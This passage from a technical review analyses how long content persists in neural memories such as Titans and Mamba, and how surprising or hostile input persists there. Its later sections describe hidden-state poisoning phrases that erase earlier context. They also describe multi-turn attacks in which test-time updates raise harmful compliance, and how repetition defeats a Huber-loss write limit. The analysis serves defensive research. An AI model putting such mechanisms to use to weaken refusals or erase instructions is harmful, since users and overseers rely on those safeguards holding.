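Waide and Lieck tested their Decision Titan on X-Maze, a task in which forgetting too fast causes failure. The agent receives up to ten instructions, each drawn from ten possibilities, waits for some number of steps, and must then repeat the instructions in order. There is no maze to navigate. The agent loses a point for each wrong instruction and each early action, so a perfect score is 0. Attention covers only five steps, so anything older must come from the memory module. The models learned by imitating 10,000 episodes from a perfect scripted player.

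Recall depended heavily on the cue. In one version of the task, each instruction came with an identifying number that appeared again when the agent had to repeat the instruction, and the models scored perfectly. In another, the only cue was a signal that the wait had ended, and the models averaged about −5.7, compared with −9 for guessing. Recall fails when no query matches the stored key, so poor recall is weak evidence that the stored information has been erased.

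For the gate experiments, Waide and Lieck used the version with identifying numbers, nine instructions, and four memory heads (copies of the memory running in parallel). They trained five runs per setting, with and without momentum.

| Delay in steps | Successful runs with momentum | Successful runs without momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 46–50 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 96–100 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

If momentum made no difference, all five successes at the shorter delay would occur with momentum only once in 252 times. At the longer delay, both successes would occur with momentum about 22% of the time, so that row is much weaker evidence.

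In every successful run with momentum, exactly one head kept η near 0.95 throughout the episode, and no head did so in the failed runs. In Waide and Lieck's example run, which had a delay of 100 steps, the forget gate α stayed near 0.3. The memory updates once every five steps, so there were 21 updates between storage and recall. They calculate that the gate alone would leave 0.7²¹, or about 0.056%, of a write by then. Since the model still recalled the instructions, they conclude that momentum had carried the information.

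Momentum wasn't strictly necessary. When Waide and Lieck trained the version without it for longer, it succeeded twice at the shorter delay, both times with an α of about 0.05. The task rewarded retention, which the models achieved through either high momentum or a low forget gate.

Success also depended partly on luck. In Decision Titan, training gradients don't pass from one chunk to the next, so training can't trace a failed recall back to the step that stored the instruction. Waide and Lieck infer that some trace of the instruction has to survive until recall by chance before training can build on it. Scores stayed at the level of guessing and then jumped to perfect. More heads gave more chances for a trace to survive. At delays of 11–15 steps, the first perfect score came after an average of 57% of training with one head and 35% with four.

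### Recalculating how much remained

The figure of 0.056% leaves out momentum. The two-rate formula derived earlier includes it. With α = 0.3, η = 0.95 and k = 21, the weight of a write is

w₂₁ = (0.95²² − 0.7²²) / (0.95 − 0.7) ≈ (0.3235 − 0.0004) / 0.25 ≈ 1.29

The write is then larger at recall than when the model made it, and about 2,300 times larger than it would be under the forget gate alone. These comparisons are calculated from the reported gate values, not measured. The calculation assumes constant gates and ignores any overwriting by later tokens.

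| Updates after the write | α = 0.3, no momentum | α = 0.3, η = 0.95 | α = 0.05, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| 21 | 0.00056 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.0000006 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 100 | under 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.022 | 0.006 |

The calculation requires both gate values to belong to the same head. Waide and Lieck give the two values separately in their text without stating this, so the assumption is based on their plot of each head's gates. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. In a head with η at 0.95, the leftover update S would still hold 34% (0.95²¹) of the write after 21 updates, even with a forget gate of 1.

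Someone monitoring only the forget gate in this run would have concluded that the memory held almost no old input. Fan and colleagues similarly warn that an LSTM's average forget gate doesn't show whether the state survives, because other gates also affect the update. For a Titans memory, the log must include at least momentum as well.

Decision Titan is very small, with three layers and a width of 32. *MDN* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that momentum also helps retention in larger models. Its Momentum DeltaNet adds momentum to a linear memory similar to Gated DeltaNet. In a 400-million-parameter language model, removing momentum cut average accuracy on retrieval tasks from 26.76% to 20.12%, while the average on commonsense reasoning hardly changed. These tasks measure whether the model finds a fact in its input, not how long a write lasts.

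Huang and colleagues also found that training diverged when they removed either the lower limit on momentum or the upper limit on the fraction of memory kept. The upper limit sets a minimum amount of forgetting, but that minimum changes with the input and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Momentum has no fixed upper limit below 1. The two limits they tested stabilise training but don't provide the constants needed to prove fading influence.

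### What ended recall

Decision Titan models trained on delays of 96–100 steps still scored perfectly at 175 steps when their position signals restarted in every chunk, but they performed worse at 200. Waide and Lieck think the most likely cause is interference (later writes corrupting earlier content) rather than the forget gate. Di Nepi and colleagues had named both gating and interference as possible reasons why their own version of Titans learned weakly at run time, but they tested neither.

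Waide and Lieck's evidence comes from the models trained at the shorter delay. The two successful runs without momentum had much lower forget gates, but their performance declined with longer delays in the same way as the runs with momentum. Waide and Lieck reason that if the forget gate were the limit, the runs with less forgetting should have performed better at longer delays.

The two-rate formula weakens this argument. The larger of 1 − α and η sets the rate of late decay, and it is about 0.95 with or without momentum. Writes in both kinds of run therefore lose about 5% per update, so we would expect a similar decline if fading were the limit. Momentum makes the old write about 3.8 times larger in total, but it also amplifies later writes, so the old write's share of the memory needn't be greater.

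Interference may still be part of the explanation. If the example run's gates kept the same values at longer delays, the weight of a write would be about 0.60 at 175 steps and 0.46 at 200. Such a small drop seems unlikely to end recall unless something was competing with the write. Decay and interference could easily both be at work, with decay shrinking the old write while new ones arrive at full strength. Setting the write strength to zero during the wait, while leaving the other gates unchanged, would help separate the two causes.

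The cause of a failed recall matters for drift because a corrupted write can still affect what the memory returns. A memory that no longer returns the right instruction may return a mixture of old and new content, which would still differ between two runs with different early input. X-Maze measures correct recall, so it can't detect this influence.

### Why long memory needs weak forgetting

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trained gates to forget slowly. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, studies recurrent models that contract uniformly. In such a model, each step multiplies the gap between two nearby states by at most some ρ below 1, whatever the input. Song limits how strongly an input can change the state (K) and how strongly the state can change the output (M). The average linear effect of an input from j − 1 steps ago is then at most

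M K ρ^(j−1)

If the correct effect fades more slowly, as a power law c·j^(−p) with p above 1 (Song writes α for p), the model's exponentially decaying limit eventually falls below it. With ρ = 0.99, p = 1.5 and the other constants equal to 1, the model's largest possible effect after 2,000 steps is about 6,000 times too small.

Song turns this into a requirement on the model. Write δ = −log ρ for the contraction margin, which is zero at the edge of stability. For a sufficiently small prediction error τ, the model must satisfy

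δ ≤ C τ^(1/(2p−1)) log(e/τ)

where C is a constant. For p = 1.5, a hundredfold reduction in error requires a margin roughly ten times smaller, apart from the logarithm. If the data contain slowly fading dependence, training for accuracy pushes a uniformly contracting model towards the edge of stability.

For a linear Titans memory without momentum, under the conditions derived earlier, a gate floor of α_min gives uniform contraction with ρ = 1 − α_min. The floor that guarantees fading therefore also limits how well the memory can follow slowly fading dependence, and training longer can't remove this conflict.

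Song tested the theory on small synthetic problems, with contexts of 64 steps in the stability test. A simple linear model left about 0.0007% of the variance unexplained when the target faded exponentially at a rate the model could match. It left 1.1% unexplained on a power-law target and 4.5% on an exponential target that faded more slowly than the model could. The difficulty therefore comes from slow fading rather than from the power law itself. As ρ approached 1, the linear model kept improving, but a gated model stopped improving with some error remaining. A ρ close to 1 is therefore not sufficient, although the theorem shows that it is necessary.

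Titans can avoid the trade-off on ordinary data because its gates depend on the input, so it can keep nearly everything on some tokens and erase heavily on others. Song notes that such models can fall outside the theorem. But a model that avoids the trade-off this way has no fixed contraction rate for all inputs, so it loses the guarantee.

### Forgetting too little beyond the training length

Larger language models provide more direct evidence that training can leave a memory unable to forget. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined Mamba-2, which has a learned decay but no momentum or error-correcting writes. In one layer, three of the first eight heads still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, the length of the training sequences. That works out to an average forget gate below 0.0000004 and a half-life of over 1.8 million tokens.

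The models performed well up to the training length and badly beyond it. Most could retrieve a five-digit number almost perfectly from texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the number was recent, because old content interfered with new content. A prompt made only of line breaks made the spread of values in some heads grow sharply once the prompt exceeded the training length, so even harmless input can take a memory outside its training range.

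Chen and colleagues then forced the trained model to forget more. They multiplied the fraction kept by 0.9999 at every step, which amounts to a gate floor of 0.0001, and scaled every write by 0.75. This reduced the failure on long texts but worsened performance on short ones. They attribute the worse performance to the weaker writes, but they changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much the floor alone would affect short texts.

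Their explanation is that the memory was too large for its training sequences. If everything in a sequence fits, the model can predict well without learning to forget. A 370-million-parameter model trained on sequences of 512 tokens forgot less as training continued. Its retrieval of numbers within 512 tokens kept improving, but later checkpoints retrieved numbers from longer texts less well than early ones did. Across model sizes, the sequence length needed for the model to learn to forget grew linearly with the size of the memory. However, Chen and colleagues tested for this learning indirectly, by checking whether prediction loss stayed under control over a million tokens. They did not check whether any particular write had faded.

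Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue instead that the models fail because long texts produce memory states that did not occur in training. To measure the effect of early text, they compare a model's next-token probabilities after a full text with those after the same text without its beginning. They call the difference Effective Remembrance, which ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect). On texts four times the training length, models that failed on long texts depended heavily on the earliest tokens.

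To keep Mamba-2 accurate on long texts, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training it while starting most sequences from the final memory state of an unrelated text. After 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters remained accurate over 32,000 tokens. Training for 500 steps extended the range to 128,000 tokens. Distant tokens also had less effect on the output. The memory's norm was higher than before at almost every position, so a large norm was not itself the problem.

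This reply affects the interpretation of *Stuffed Mamba* more than its measurements. A model can learn to work with a full memory without losing all distant information. In a related experiment, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu fine-tuned a 780-million-parameter model from noisy starting states, and it retrieved a number perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. A model can therefore perform well on long texts while retaining information for a very long time, including harmful information.

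Effective Remembrance comes close to testing whether the influence of early text fades, but it removes that text instead of replacing it. The shorter run therefore also starts from an empty memory at a later point, which may account for some of the difference. The measure is also an average over ordinary text, so it could be near zero even if a few inputs had lasting effects. Trained memories do treat different content differently. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tried to reconstruct text from the memory's contents and found that Mamba models lost substantially more of mathematical tokens, organisation names and non-standard English dialects than of other text.

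Write strength can adapt to the training length too. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that DeltaNet, which has no general decay, collapsed on inputs longer than those in training, apparently because training had fitted its write rates to that range. A version with decay stayed nearly stable. Decay can evidently help at lengths not covered in training, as long as the model applies it.

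None of these experiments records the gates of a Titans memory trained on language. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude Titans because it does more than decay. Its error-correcting writes may remove old content that Mamba-2 would keep, and its momentum may preserve content that the forget gate appears to remove.

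## Testing whether surprising or hostile input is written more strongly and kept longer

Hostile text could outlast ordinary text in a neural memory because its writes are larger, because later text fails to overwrite them, or because it pushes the gates toward settings that favour it. The update rule allows a rough comparison of these effects, which shows that a larger write makes the text last only a little longer. As before, formulas and worked numbers with no named source are derivations that use invented settings.

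### Larger writes

In a linear memory, the gradient is proportional to the prediction error times the key. Because Behrouz and colleagues scale keys to length 1, a write has size 2θ‖Mk − v‖. The key k and the target v are both computed from the token, so surprise measures a mismatch between the token and the memory's current contents, not whether a statement is true or useful.

Suppose a document gives a wrong sales figure five times and the correct figure once. By the fifth time, the memory may return the wrong figure so accurately that the repetition barely changes it. The correct figure then causes a large write. This example is simplified, since the memory stores vectors computed from tokens, not whole claims. Unfamiliarity alone also counts as surprise. If a key is at right angles to every stored key, a linear memory returns zero, and the size of the error equals the full length of v,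 whatever the token means.

*On Memory* (2025) compares memory designs for world models, which predict what a scene will look like next. Versions with a Titans memory did worse than the baseline on most measures of image reconstruction, although their error in the model's internal representation was lower. The paper suggests one reason may be that Titans retains surprising input, which isn't necessarily useful for predicting the next frame because that depends mostly on recent frames. It also cites biased training gradients as a cause, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of surprise.

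*AURA* (2026) describes a robot memory in which a small network learns to select which steps to write, using the prediction error, a summary of the current frame and the memory's previous output. Most steps write nothing and leave the memory unchanged, so an earlier bad write could survive a long uneventful stretch intact.

A larger write does last longer. If two writes decay at the same constant rate and one starts r times larger, the larger one reaches any given size later by

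ln r / [−ln(1 − α)] tokens, or roughly (ln r)/α.

For a write eight times larger and α = 0.01, the delay is 2.079/0.01005, or about 207 tokens.

| Relative size of the write | Extra tokens at α = 0.01 | at α = 0.001 | at α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| 8 | 207 | 2,078 | 20,793 |
| 100 | 458 | 4,603 | 46,049 |
| 1,000 | 687 | 6,904 | 69,074 |

Making the write 1,000 times larger instead of eight times larger extends its survival by 480 tokens when the forget gate α is 0.01. Lowering α to 0.0001 extends the survival of the eight-times-larger write by more than 20,000 tokens. Anyone worried about persistence should therefore check the gate before the size of the gradient.

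The logarithm applies to the time a write takes to shrink to a fixed size. The larger write stays eight times the size of an ordinary write made at the same moment, as long as both decay at the same rate. If the model normalises the memory's output, this ratio can matter more than the absolute size of either write.

### Slower overwriting of rare keys

Equal decay is a poor assumption for a memory that corrects its errors, because later tokens also overwrite what earlier ones stored. For a linear memory without momentum, the update derived earlier is

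M_t = M_{t−1}[(1 − α)I − 2θkkᵀ] + 2θvkᵀ

The bracket acts on everything already in the memory, and the last term adds the new content. To see what happens to one old write, suppose an earlier token stored content a under a key u of length 1. The write is the matrix auᵀ, and a query equal to u retrieves a from it. After one later token with key k, the same query retrieves

a[1 − α − 2θ(u·k)²]

Here u·k is the overlap between the two keys, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. An identical key erases an extra 2θ of the old content, beyond what the forget gate erases. A key with an overlap of one half erases a quarter of that extra amount, and a key at right angles erases nothing extra.

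Suppose θ is 0.05, α is 0.001, and the memory makes one write of equal size under each of two keys, one common and one rare. The common key returns every tenth token, the rare key never returns, and all other keys are orthogonal to both. The rare key's write keeps 99.9% of its size at each token. The common key's write does the same on nine tokens out of ten, but on the tenth it keeps 1 − 0.001 − 0.1 = 89.9%.

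| Later tokens | Old write left, common key | Old write left, rare key | Old write left, rare key with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.5% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 500 | 0.31% | 60.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 36.8% | 100% |

A write's half-life is about 60 tokens under the common key and 693 under the rare one. The write under the common key would have to start about 38,000 times larger for the two to be equally large after 1,000 tokens. So which key a token uses can matter far more than how surprising the token is. If α is zero, the write under the rare key never fades.

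Whether writes under rare keys last longer than writes under common keys depends on the type of memory. In Mamba-2, which doesn't overwrite, both fade at the same rate. In DeltaNet, which has no general decay, a write under a key that never recurs stays forever. In Gated DeltaNet and Titans, writes under rare keys fade, but less than writes under common keys.

Real keys are rarely at exact right angles. If later keys pointed in random directions in a 64-dimensional space, their average squared overlap with any fixed key would be 1/64. With the same θ and α, overwriting would then remove an average of about 0.16% of an old write per token, in addition to the 0.1% that the forget gate removes. This would shorten the half-life from 693 tokens to about 270. A rare key keeps the full 693-token half-life only if later keys have almost no overlap with it.

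Hostile text may not do this, because the matrix that computes keys stays fixed after training and may map strange text to the same directions as ordinary text. There is also some evidence against it from the study described earlier that reconstructed text from Mamba's memory, where organisation names and non-standard dialects were among the content the models lost most. But Mamba lacks the error-correcting writes that produce the rare-key effect, so this doesn't settle the question for Titans. Measuring how much the keys of hostile text overlap with the keys of later text would be more informative.

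A rare key also limits when the stored content matters, because only queries that resemble the key retrieve much of it. The content may have little effect until the conversation returns to its subject. Writes are less separate in a deep memory because different keys use the same hidden units, so later tokens can change an old write even when their keys are orthogonal to its key.

### Gates set by the input

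Titans computes a write strength θ_t, a momentum gate η_t and a forget gate α_t from each token. The forget gate scales the old memory M_{t−1} and the momentum gate scales the previous update S_{t−1}, neither of which contains the token's own write. Of the three, only θ_t affects the size of that write. A token can therefore produce a strong write and erase or preserve earlier memory, but the gates computed from later tokens determine how long its own write lasts.

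A long passage has more control because its later tokens set the gates applied to its earlier writes. Suppose a 200-token passage makes 200 equal writes, with no momentum or overwriting. If α stays at 0.01, the total left at the end equals 87 full writes. If every token sets α to zero, all 200 remain, 2.3 times as much. Once ordinary text brings α back to 0.01, this larger total decays to 87 in about 83 tokens. To last much longer, the passage would have to affect the gates of the text that follows. It could do this through an attention window or the memory's own output, since both can feed into the gates of higher layers.

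A hostile passage can gain more influence by erasing older content than by protecting its own writes. If its first token sets α to 1 and η to 0, the memory then holds only what the passage writes. Those writes decay no more slowly afterwards, but they no longer compete with anything written earlier, including the trained starting state.

Experiments provide evidence of such erasure in Mamba, where one input-dependent step size controls both how much old state a channel keeps and how strongly it writes. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) placed short hostile phrases after a research abstract, added six other abstracts, and then asked true-or-false questions about the first one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model scored 0.24 without a hostile phrase and 0.09 on average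 with one. Five of the seven phrases caused statistically significant drops in accuracy, of 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

Even without the phrases, only about 62% of the Mamba model's answers were correct. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter Transformer, never scored below 0.98 on the same test. But SmolLM3 had been fine-tuned to follow instructions and Mamba had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory.

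Le Mercier and colleagues compared the first layer's memory state after an abstract followed by a hostile input with its state after the hostile input alone. With the best six-token input they found, the two states had a cosine similarity of 0.997, so six tokens had removed nearly all trace of the abstract from that layer. The worst loss of accuracy tracked unusually large activity in the middle layers much more closely than it tracked this erasure, which wasn't enough by itself to cause it.

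These results show that input-dependent gates can respond very strongly to a few tokens. They cover the loss of earlier content, but not how long the hostile input remained. Titans could respond more or less strongly than these gates, because it has separate gates for writing and forgetting and its writes depend on the current error.

### Limiting extreme writes with a Huber loss

One defence is to limit how much a single large error can write. MIRAS, the design framework in *It's All Connected*, includes a model called Yaad that replaces squared error with a Huber loss, a standard tool for reducing the effect of outliers in statistics. For an error a and a threshold δ, the loss is

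- a²/2 if |a| ≤ δ
- δ(|a| − δ/2) if |a| > δ

Below the threshold, the gradient grows with the error. Above it, the gradient stays at size δ, so an error of 100δ causes the same write as an error of 2δ. For a linear memory with keys of length 1 and a threshold on the length of the whole error vector, no write can be larger than θδ. In Google's plain-language account, Behrouz and colleagues present the loss as protection against one-off errors, such as a single typo in a large document.

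Behrouz and colleagues give several forms of the rule, and the one in Yaad is less smooth than the textbook version. Above the threshold, it multiplies δ by the gradient of the absolute error, which has the same size in every output coordinate. Taken literally, with 64 outputs and the same δ for each, this gives a linear memory writes of size 2θδ just below the threshold and 8θδ just above it. Write size is still capped, but errors between δ and 4δ cause larger writes than they would under squared error.

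The published tests don't show that the Huber loss helps the memory resist unusual input. In one test, models had to find a planted fact in 8,000 tokens of synthetic noise. Yaad succeeded 94.4% of the time, compared with 98.6% for DeltaNet, which uses squared error. The best result, 98.8%, came from another MIRAS model, Moneta. Behrouz and colleagues credit this to the robustness of its error measure and retention gate. But Moneta uses the cube of the absolute error, so doubling an error quadruples the gradient, which means its success can't come from limiting large errors.

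On a harder version of the task with 4,000 tokens, Yaad found the fact 67.4% of the time and Gated DeltaNet 24.4%. Memora, a third MIRAS model, which uses squared error, scored 70.4%. The improvement over Gated DeltaNet therefore doesn't require a Huber loss, and it may come from the deep memory or other features the MIRAS models share.

Yaad also computes the threshold δ from each token, so unusual text may be able to raise the limit meant to contain its effect. Fixing δ would prevent this but reduce accuracy somewhat. In an ablation study, the full Yaad model had an average language-modelling score of 53.98. It scored 53.04 without the absolute-error part of the loss and 52.19 with a threshold that didn't depend on the input. The fixed threshold that a guarantee would require did worse than no limit on large errors. The differences are small, and Behrouz and colleagues give no error ranges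 for them.

Even a fixed δ wouldn't limit the write strength θ. In a deep memory, the size of a write also depends on how strongly the output responds to each weight, which the Huber loss doesn't restrict. The loss also doesn't affect hostile text that resembles its surroundings and causes only moderate errors.

Repetition is another way around the limit. Take a memory with a single weight that starts at zero, with every key equal to 1, θ = 0.05, α = 0.01 and δ = 1. A series of identical hostile tokens then tries to store the value 10. (The squared error here includes the same factor of one half as the Huber loss.)

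| Identical hostile tokens | Memory output with squared error | Memory output with Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 8.32 | 3.17 |
| 300 | 8.33 | 4.75 |

The Huber loss makes the first write ten times smaller, but after 100 tokens the memory still returns 3.17. The forget gate α caps the output at θδ/α, which is 5 with these settings. With α at zero, enough repetition would store the full value of 10 under either loss.

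The Huber loss also slows legitimate corrections, because it limits the correcting writes too. If ordinary tokens with the same key and a value of 0 follow the 300 hostile tokens, it takes 35 of them to bring the output below 1 with squared error. With the Huber loss it takes 49, even though the output starts much lower. Limiting writes is clearly beneficial when the hostile input is a single token, but it can help preserve what a long hostile passage stored.

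### Conversations with updates on and off

The closest experiments on hostile text used language models that update an adapter or their ordinary weights, rather than Titans memories. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The experiments tested whether updating on hostile text changes later behaviour, but none measured how the effect fades as the model processes harmless input afterwards.

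One of the update rules resembles the surprise-based writing in Titans. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, let a model adapt to unlabelled questions by training on each question's text. They found that questions with high perplexity contributed more to the improvement, and that training on very predictable questions could make the model worse. Their rule therefore skips a question x if its perplexity P(x) is at or below a threshold P₀. Otherwise, it multiplies the training loss by

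S(x) = λP(x)/P₀

where λ is a constant. A question with twice the perplexity gets twice the weight. This is surprise about the next word across a whole question, whereas a Titans memory measures its error in mapping one key to one value.

In harmless use, the weighting added little to the benefit of updating the model. Updating an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved its scores in four subject areas by 30% to 84% relative to the original model. Adding selection and weighting by perplexity improved them by a further 0.6% to 5.1%.

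Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested the same kind of rule on hostile conversations. They ran 100 sessions on each of four open models, with each session aimed at a different harmful behaviour. A session had twelve user messages. After the model answered each of the first eleven, they updated an adapter on that message, but not on the model's answer. The twelfth message was the harmful request, which the model answered without a further update.

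Every session ran twice with the same user messages, once with updates on and once with updates off. The model's answers could differ between runs, so the comparison includes any effect the updates had on the conversation before the final answer. Another language model scored each final answer from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, and a score of 7 or more counted as a successful attack. In the greedy test, the model always chose the most likely next token. In the best-of-ten test, an attack succeeded if at least one of ten sampled answers complied.

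| Model | Greedy, updates off | Greedy, updates on | Best of ten, updates off | Best of ten, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Averaged over the four models, updates raised harmful compliance by 13.00 percentage points in the greedy test and by 22.25 points in the best-of-ten test. The two models that resisted best with fixed weights had the largest best-of-ten increases. Refusals can weaken even without earlier hostile messages. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that training adapters only on the harmful prompt being answered raised average best-of-ten compliance from 4% to 17%, although compliance barely changed in the larger models.

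Feng and colleagues' experiment shows that hostile text can change behaviour through run-time updates. It did not measure how quickly the change decays, because the harmful request came immediately after the eleventh update and the system discarded the adapter when the session ended. The adapters had no input-dependent forget gate, and a memory with strong forgetting might have lost some of the change before the harmful request.

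### How much surprise contributed

The log-perplexity threshold kept out almost none of the hostile messages, as expected of a rule meant to discard familiar text. Feng and colleagues ran the main experiment with the threshold at 0 and then raised it to 3, the value Hu and colleagues had chosen. At 3, the rule skipped at most 2.0% of the hostile messages for any model, and compliance in the greedy and best-of-ten tests changed by at most 4 points.

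The hostile messages also don't stand out much by this measure. In Hu and colleagues' harmless data, about 95% of questions exceeded the same threshold before the model had adapted to them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and scored slightly different text, but it suggests that most questions, harmless or hostile, are surprising enough to exceed the threshold.

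The threshold comparison is a weaker test of the weighting than it seems. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 divides the weight of every remaining message by the same factor, about 20. But Feng and colleagues trained the adapters with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor largely cancels. The two settings therefore differ mainly in the few messages that one of them skipped. Testing whether surprise made the hostile updates stronger would require comparing this weighting with equal weights for all messages.

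A test with replacement text gives better evidence. The model still received and answered the original hostile messages, but after each answer it updated on a different text. The averages below are calculated from Feng and colleagues' results for the four models.

| Text used for the updates | Change in greedy compliance (points) | Change in best-of-ten compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The original hostile messages | +13.00 | +22.25 |
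| Harmless questions on the same topic | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Hostile messages on a different topic | +0.25 | +4.50 |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | −2.50 | −0.25 |

Individual models differed from the updates-off result by more than these averages did, by up to 8 points in the greedy test and up to 11 in the best-of-ten test. But all three kinds of replacement text removed most of the increase, so neither the right topic nor harmful content was enough on its own to produce it.

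The hostile messages on different topics are especially informative about surprise. Feng and colleagues took them from the other sessions and used each session's messages exactly once. Since each update depended only on the message and the current adapter, the 100 sessions produced essentially the same set of adapters as before, but paired them with different final requests. The updates were just as large and the text just as surprising, yet the best-of-ten increase fell from 22.25 points to 4.50. The match between the stored text and the later request must account for most of the difference. Swapping transcripts and adapters between sessions supports the same conclusion. An adapter has no explicit keys, but its behavior here is similar to that of a memory that returns stored content only when a query resembles the key.

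Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other kinds of hostile message streams and found that updates did not consistently make them more effective. In the first, updates changed best-of-ten compliance by between −16 and +4 points. In the second, they changed every measure by at most 2.5 points on every model. The first stream also became less surprising as the adapter learned. Between the second and fourth updates, its median log-perplexity fell from 3.1–3.9 to 1.5–2.0, depending on the model.

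When Feng and colleagues repeated the final request at every turn, updates changed best-of-ten compliance by at most 2 points on three models but raised it from 4% to 26% on Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffling the original eleven messages lowered compliance both with and without updates, but updates still added 16 to 26 points in the best-of-ten test, so the increase didn't depend on one particular message coming just before the request.

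## Checking what else forgetting removes

The forget gate weakens useful content as fast as harmful content. It can remove the trained starting state, facts from earlier in a document, and instructions that the model should still be following. As before, worked numbers with no named source are calculated from invented settings.

### The trained starting state

The unrolled rule derived earlier multiplies the trained starting state M_0 by β_t, the product of all the 1 − α factors so far. If nothing is written to the memory, its distance from M_0 after t tokens is therefore (1 − β_t)‖M_0‖. This distance starts at zero and grows with every token for which α is above zero, so forgetting alone makes the memory drift, even when nothing unusual has happened.

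With α at 0.01, forgetting shrinks the trained state M_0 toward zero, leaving 4.9% of it (0.99³⁰⁰) after 300 tokens.

Now suppose the memory makes one unusual write at the start, half the size of M_0 and at right angles to it, and no others afterwards. Its distance from the trained state is ‖M_0‖√((1 − β_t)² + (β_t/2)²). The table gives distances as a fraction of ‖M_0‖.

| Tokens | M_0 left | Distance from M_0, no writes | Distance from M_0, one odd write |
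|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 51 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Forgetting reduces total drift for only 22 tokens. After 51 tokens, the memory is again as far from its trained state, M_0, as it was right after the odd write, and the distance keeps growing. By token 300, the runs with and without the odd write are almost identical, so its effect has faded, but both are far from M_0. The distance from M_0 alone would therefore look alarming even in a run where nothing went wrong.

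Momentum doesn't protect the starting state M_0 the way it protects writes, because the leftover update S contains only past gradients. Waide and Lieck's figure of 0.056% was far too low for the stored instruction, but it is about right for M_0 in a head with that forget gate.

Later writes generally won't rebuild M_0 either, because ordinary training fitted it to a large body of text and the inner loop stores only the keys and values in the current input.

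In a deep memory, decay towards zero can also weaken the ability to write. The earlier memory with two weights, whose output is b × max(0, a × key), shows how this happens. With both weights at 0.5, a key of 1 and a target value of 1, the error and the gradient on each weight both have size 0.75. After 300 tokens at α = 0.01 without writes, both weights are about 0.025. The error has grown to almost 1, but the gradient has shrunk to about 0.05 because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. At exactly zero, this memory couldn't write at all. A linear memory, by contrast, usually makes larger writes when it is empty.

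Losing M_0 needn't make the model perform worse. Behrouz and colleagues trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, and at a constant α of 0.01 the average weight of M_0 over such a sequence would be only 2.5%, so the rest of the model would have learned to work mostly without it. The loss matters more for testing, because 61% of M_0 remains after a 50-token prompt. Safety tests that use short prompts therefore run while most of M_0 is present, though it soon fades in a long session.

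A reset limits the loss to one sequence. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a related design in which the run-time weights return to their learned starting values between sequences. *ParaTTT* decays only the changes made since training, which avoids the loss within a sequence too.

The other trained parts of Titans are fixed at run time, so they don't decay. They include the persistent memory, a set of input-independent vectors that the model places before its input. In the "memory as a context" version, attention covers these vectors along with every segment of text. In the "memory as a layer" version, the equations pass them through the memory module before applying an ordinary attention window, so their effect late in a long text may depend on that module.

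The forget gate can't erase safe behaviour that training put into these fixed parts, although it can still change what they receive from the memory. But the persistent vectors can't hold an instruction that a user gives at run time. They also contributed little in the original ablation, where removing them lowered long-context accuracy from 92.68% to 92.49%.

### Input that causes erasure

When the gate depends on the input, some inputs can make the memory forget much faster than usual. Le Mercier and colleagues give a general argument for Mamba. Suppose every token in a short passage leaves at most a fraction ρ of the old state, and the last token adds new content of size m. After L tokens, at most ρ^L of the old state h remains, which is smaller than the new content once

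L > ln(‖h‖/m) / (−ln ρ)

If the old state is ten times the size of the new content, it shrinks below that content's size after 230 tokens when the gate keeps a fraction ρ = 0.99 of the state per token, but after only four when ρ = 0.5. This comparison is slightly incomplete because it considers one piece of new content, which other pieces could partly cancel. Every token shrinks a Mamba state a little, which isn't dangerous in itself, but training may leave some inputs for which the gate keeps very little. The damage is then permanent, because later tokens can return the gate to normal but can't restore what it removed. A gate floor doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the model from forgetting too little.

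Their test used 120 research paper abstracts, with two true-or-false questions about each. The Mamba model's drop in score, reported earlier, is a 62% loss of skill relative to guessing, but only about seven percentage points in accuracy. The hostile phrases barely affected SmolLM3, but Pythia is a closer match because it is a Transformer with the same size and training data as the Mamba model. However, Pythia scored 0.03 without the phrases and 0.05 with them, so it was close to guessing in both cases and had almost no skill to lose.

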